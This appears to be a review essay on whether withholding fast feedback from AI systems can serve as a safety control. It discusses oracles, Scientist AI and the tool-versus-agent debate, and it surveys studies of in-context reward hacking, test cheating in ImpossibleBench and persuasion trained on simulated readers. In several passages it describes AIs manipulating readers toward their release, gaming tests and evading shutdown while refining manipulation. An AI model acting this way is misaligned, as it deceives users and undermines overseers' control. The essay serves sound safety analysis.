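The hope behind letting an AI act only through human readers is that slow feedback would make it harder for the AI to pursue goals its developers don't share. A coding agent that writes a faulty function can run it, read the error and fix it within a minute. If everything an AI writes goes to people who decide what to do with it, the AI may wait weeks to learn whether a plan worked. If it wanted something its developers don't want it to have, such as more computing power, a plan that needed debugging would probably fail before the AI could fix it.

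Having people carry out an AI's suggestions provides two protections. People can refuse a bad suggestion, and they keep the AI from seeing results quickly. Requiring a person to approve an agent's every command provides only the first protection, because the agent still sees each result in seconds. Experiments on execution feedback provide evidence only about the second.

### Tools, oracles and Scientist AI

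The proposal draws heavily on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of an AI safety charity by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky defines a tool as a system that uses a fixed set of data to calculate which action would best achieve an aim, then explains the answer to a person. An agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it ranks routes but the user does the driving. If a tool needs more data, it can suggest how to collect them, and people can gradually let it do more of the collection itself.

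In his essay, Karnofsky mainly argued that a tool has no aims of its own and so no reason to mislead anyone. But he also wrote that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops", which is the principle behind withholding feedback. He was criticising people who might release a powerful AI based on an untested theory, while the withholding proposal applies the principle to the AI's plans.

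Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, made a more pessimistic assumption. Their oracle can only answer questions, but it would manipulate its readers into releasing it if that earned a reward. In their "counterfactual" design, the system occasionally hides an answer from everyone, waits for the real outcome and scores the answer automatically. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

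where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, F is the outcome, o is the prediction, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². Influencing readers earns the oracle nothing, because its reward is zero whenever there are any.

One experiment trained an oracle, a small neural network, to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. It learned only from predictions that were kept hidden. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction, so a company heading for a profit of 6 made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. (*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) also raises this problem of advice that changes the outcome it describes.) The oracle's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. An oracle that learned from published predictions could have removed that error too,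 by predicting 10.5, which would then have been the company's actual profit. Training only on hidden predictions makes the published ones less accurate, but it keeps the oracle from learning how its answers affect the world.

Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, does learn from what happens after people read its answers, but it can only choose answers from a short list that its owners consider safe.

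*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system, called "Scientist AI", that would generate theories to explain data and estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Its training would involve no feedback loop with the outside world, and it would keep no memory between questions. In scientific research, it would suggest informative experiments for people to run. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do, carrying out the answer and adding the result to the next question. This procedure is close to the ReAct loop and takes very little software.

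### The case that agents will win

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that people will restore the feedback loop, partly because waiting for a person is slow. If a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. If the person takes an hour and the AI a minute, removing the person makes the process 61 times as fast, and this gain grows as the AI improves.

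Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that acts can choose what to learn from and test its best guess. AlphaGo learned to play Go at a professional level by imitating human games, then surpassed all human players by playing against itself. An agent can also match a tool by not acting, so it should never do worse.

That last step assumes, as Branwen notes, that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. Many of the models in the repair experiments had not learned this. Some did worse after seeing their failed programs than when they started afresh, and *RLEF* found that repair worked better than starting afresh only after training. Branwen's argument is therefore more convincing as a forecast about trained agents than as a claim about any model with a feedback loop.

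### Four premises

For withholding fast feedback to work as a safety measure, four things have to be true:

1. Feedback makes the AI much more capable.
2. Much of this gain depends on getting the feedback quickly.
3. The AI can't make up the difference with predictions, simulations or many drafts.
4. People will accept the loss of capability.

The first three are in tension with the fourth. The more feedback adds, the more protection withholding it gives, but the more performance it sacrifices and the more there is to gain by breaking the rule. The proposal makes most sense if dangerous tasks depend on fast feedback much more than the tasks people want done.

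### How much capability depends on feedback and speed

Evidence for the first premise varies by task. Feedback helped a lot for GPT-4o in the cooking simulator, in AlphaEvolve's search and in the oracle-test runs by Tao and colleagues, but it made little difference to the commercial agents that Lin and colleagues tested.

Results from a model trained to use feedback strengthen the premise that AI systems gain from it. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to revise programs after seeing a failed test. On LiveCodeBench, the model solved 26.8% of problems with its first program, 34.9% after three revisions and 38.5% by the end of a longer run. Some of this gain comes from the extra attempts, because the baseline is a single answer, but the model kept improving well beyond the three turns used in training.

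A rule against fast feedback also withholds less information than it seems to, because people can put facts about the situation in the prompt. But they can't include facts that become known only after an attempt.

The second premise has the weakest support. In the simple model of delay, slow results hurt most when many attempts must build on one another, but no coding experiment has varied the delay by itself. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which limiting an agent's turns cut costs by 24% to 68% with little effect on the share of tasks solved, which suggests that many rounds of feedback are unnecessary in ordinary repair. An AI pursuing a goal over several years might not need quick results either, since it could correct its plan dozens of times even if each result took a month.

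### Substitutes for real feedback

Predicting what code will do can partly replace running it. This works fairly well for short programs, but an agent solved fewer tasks with predicted test results than with real ones. Drafting many answers helps only if something can later pick out the good ones. A person could do this for a few drafts, but probably not for a thousand.

Simulation can be a much better substitute for real-world feedback where the rules are known. AlphaGo's practice games show the value of acting and observing, but they took place entirely inside a computer, so withholding real-world feedback would not have stopped it from becoming superhuman.

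Records of other systems' attempts can help too. The *COBALT* method collected attempts in advance with one version of a model, then trained other versions to continue from them. It still ran and graded each new program, so the models did not learn without execution. But it shows that one system can benefit from feedback another has collected, and an AI whose output goes only to human readers could study published records of what agents tried and what happened.

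People are harder to simulate than Go, but simulations of them may be good enough to replace the real feedback being withheld. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 different people who compared pairs of messages, and the training reinforced the messages they preferred. For the sales task, El and Zou then asked real people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. These people chose the trained Llama model's description over the original model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%).

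The model had become more persuasive to people without any feedback from them. The effect is modest and comes from one model and one task in which nobody spent money. It is still the most direct evidence on the third premise, because the skill that improved is influence through readers. It suggests that withholding real readers' reactions is not enough if developers also train the AI on fast reactions from simulated readers.

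### Whether people will accept the loss

Developers have already chosen agents in most of the settings where fast feedback is useful. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says this is because users want agents and companies make money by building them. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to build them to persist.

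Even a tool that does exactly what its owner asks could recommend restoring fast feedback. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan that uses only the owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge. Someone would have to recognise this as a safety problem and reject what looks like good advice.

Karnofsky considered the objection that competing teams would build agents to gain power. He replied that a team this reckless would ignore other safety methods too, so the remedy is security that stops people from launching unsafe agents. That is a fair answer to anyone who proposes a different technical fix, but it also means the proposal depends on outside enforcement. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that their design needs laws and treaties.

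The coding results suggest that people might accept a narrow limit on fast feedback more easily than a general one. Without execution, Claude Code used fewer tokens and solved nearly as many tasks, but few users would accept a general rule that made them wait for a person to fetch every file. A workable rule might let an AI read, search and test code in a sealed environment, while withholding quick feedback on how its actions affect people and outside systems. This rule would hinder work such as online sales much more, because the goal there is to produce those effects.

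Human review may also weaken as the AI improves. Branwen points to drivers who follow GPS directions without thinking and chess players whose corrections to a computer's moves eventually did more harm than good. A reviewer who approves everything still slows the AI down but no longer catches bad first plans.

### When the loop changes what a model pursues

Feedback can also affect safety by changing what a model optimizes for. Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024) had a language model repeatedly revise tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets became more toxic as engagement rose. The model's weights did not change, so the feedback loop alone caused the rise in toxicity. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as a model optimizing a substitute for the real objective while it processes its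 own earlier outputs.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan et al., 2024) summarises that result and reports a related problem in essay editing. GPT-3.5 edited each of 23 college application essays five times, while a second copy scored the essay and suggested changes. The second copy's scores climbed well above those of human graders, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. Another copy that had not seen the earlier rounds mostly agreed with the human graders, so the inflated scores came from the repeated exchange and not simply from using a model as judge. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and its later essays also improved by human standards.

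A later experiment in *COBALT* swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 programming problems, then returned one failing test per turn. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse than on their first attempts. Claude's score kept falling over the turns, although it had risen when the tests were correct. The most common mistake for most models was to reinterpret the task so that the wrong test made sense.

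Whether this counts as reward hacking is debatable, because a failed test is usually good evidence of what the user wants, and a model that changes its answer may simply rely too much on feedback. The training results are more worrying, because ordinary training with feedback raised the number of such errors by the Qwen model from 229 to 855. Adding misleading feedback to the training reduced the number to 85 and raised the share of these problems solved at the last turn from 41.4% to 50.5%. It also made the model slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, apparently because the model relied less on correct feedback.

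Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured the benefit and the harm of the same loop. They altered tests to contradict the written instructions, so that a program could pass only by breaking the instructions. Allowing up to ten submissions, with feedback on failures, had these average effects across the models:

| | One submission | Several, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
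| Ordinary SWE-bench tasks passed | 80% | 83% |
| Impossible tasks passed by cheating | 33% | 38% |

Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. The drop in cheating supports the safety case for withholding feedback, although models often cheated even when they had only one submission. Other measures reduced cheating without removing the feedback. When models could stop and flag a task for a person, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. On a set of shorter tasks, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. To reduce this kind of cheating, such measures are probably worth trying before withholding feedback.

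Withholding fast results within a task does not prevent slower feedback through later training. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) warns that developers may use the outcomes of deployment to train the next model, which would reinforce any exploitative behaviour that succeeded. El and Zou's experiments with simulated audiences give some idea of the risk. After one form of training, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, but most of the study's other measures of harmful content rose for both models. A rule that only delays results would still allow this slower feedback. The counterfactual oracle would prevent it, because it never learns from answers that people have read.

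### From code to human readers

Feedback on benchmark code differs in nearly every important way from feedback on recommendations made to human readers. A test takes seconds and returns the same result each time, and the agent can restore the original code afterwards. A reader may ignore a recommendation, carry out half of it or combine it with someone else's. If sales then rise, the recommendation may not have contributed. Even in the simulated produce business, models struggled to connect causes with delayed effects.

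Feedback that is slow and noisy for each reader can still be plentiful in total if a system has many readers. Distinguishing a message that persuades 51% of people from one that persuades 50% takes about 40,000 readers per message, assuming the usual statistical standards and an 80% chance of finding the difference. An adviser to one company could never collect that much evidence, but a service with millions of users could do so in a day if the AI or its developers can see the results.

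Mistakes are a stronger limit on manipulation, because an AI can retry after failing a coding test, but a reader who notices manipulation may warn others or have the AI shut down. If each attempt carries an independent 5% risk of this, an AI has a 36% chance of getting through 20 attempts without either happening. Faster feedback would not remove that risk, though it might help the AI learn which attempts were safer. The protection depends on readers noticing the manipulation, which a persuasive AI may be good at preventing.

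These differences make it hard to extrapolate from the coding results. Agents lose little without execution partly because they can read the code, but nobody can read a person's future decisions that way. Feedback might therefore help agents much more with influencing people than with fixing bugs, which would favour withholding it. On the other hand, language models have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and El and Zou's result suggests that they can already improve their persuasion through simulation. A sufficiently capable AI might also succeed on its first attempt, and withholding feedback protects less as first attempts improve.

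Human readers can also give fast feedback. In a conversation, a person who doubts a suggestion says so within a minute, and the AI can try another argument. The AI learns almost at once whether it is persuading the person, even though it may wait months to see what happens in the world. The same problem arises in Karnofsky's own example, a navigation service. With live traffic data, the service can detect within minutes how drivers responded to its routes, even though people do all the driving. Withholding fast feedback on influence would therefore mean restricting conversation as well as action, for example by allowing one answer per question and keeping no memory between questions, as Bengio and colleagues propose. It would also mean giving up the follow-up questions that make an AI adviser useful.
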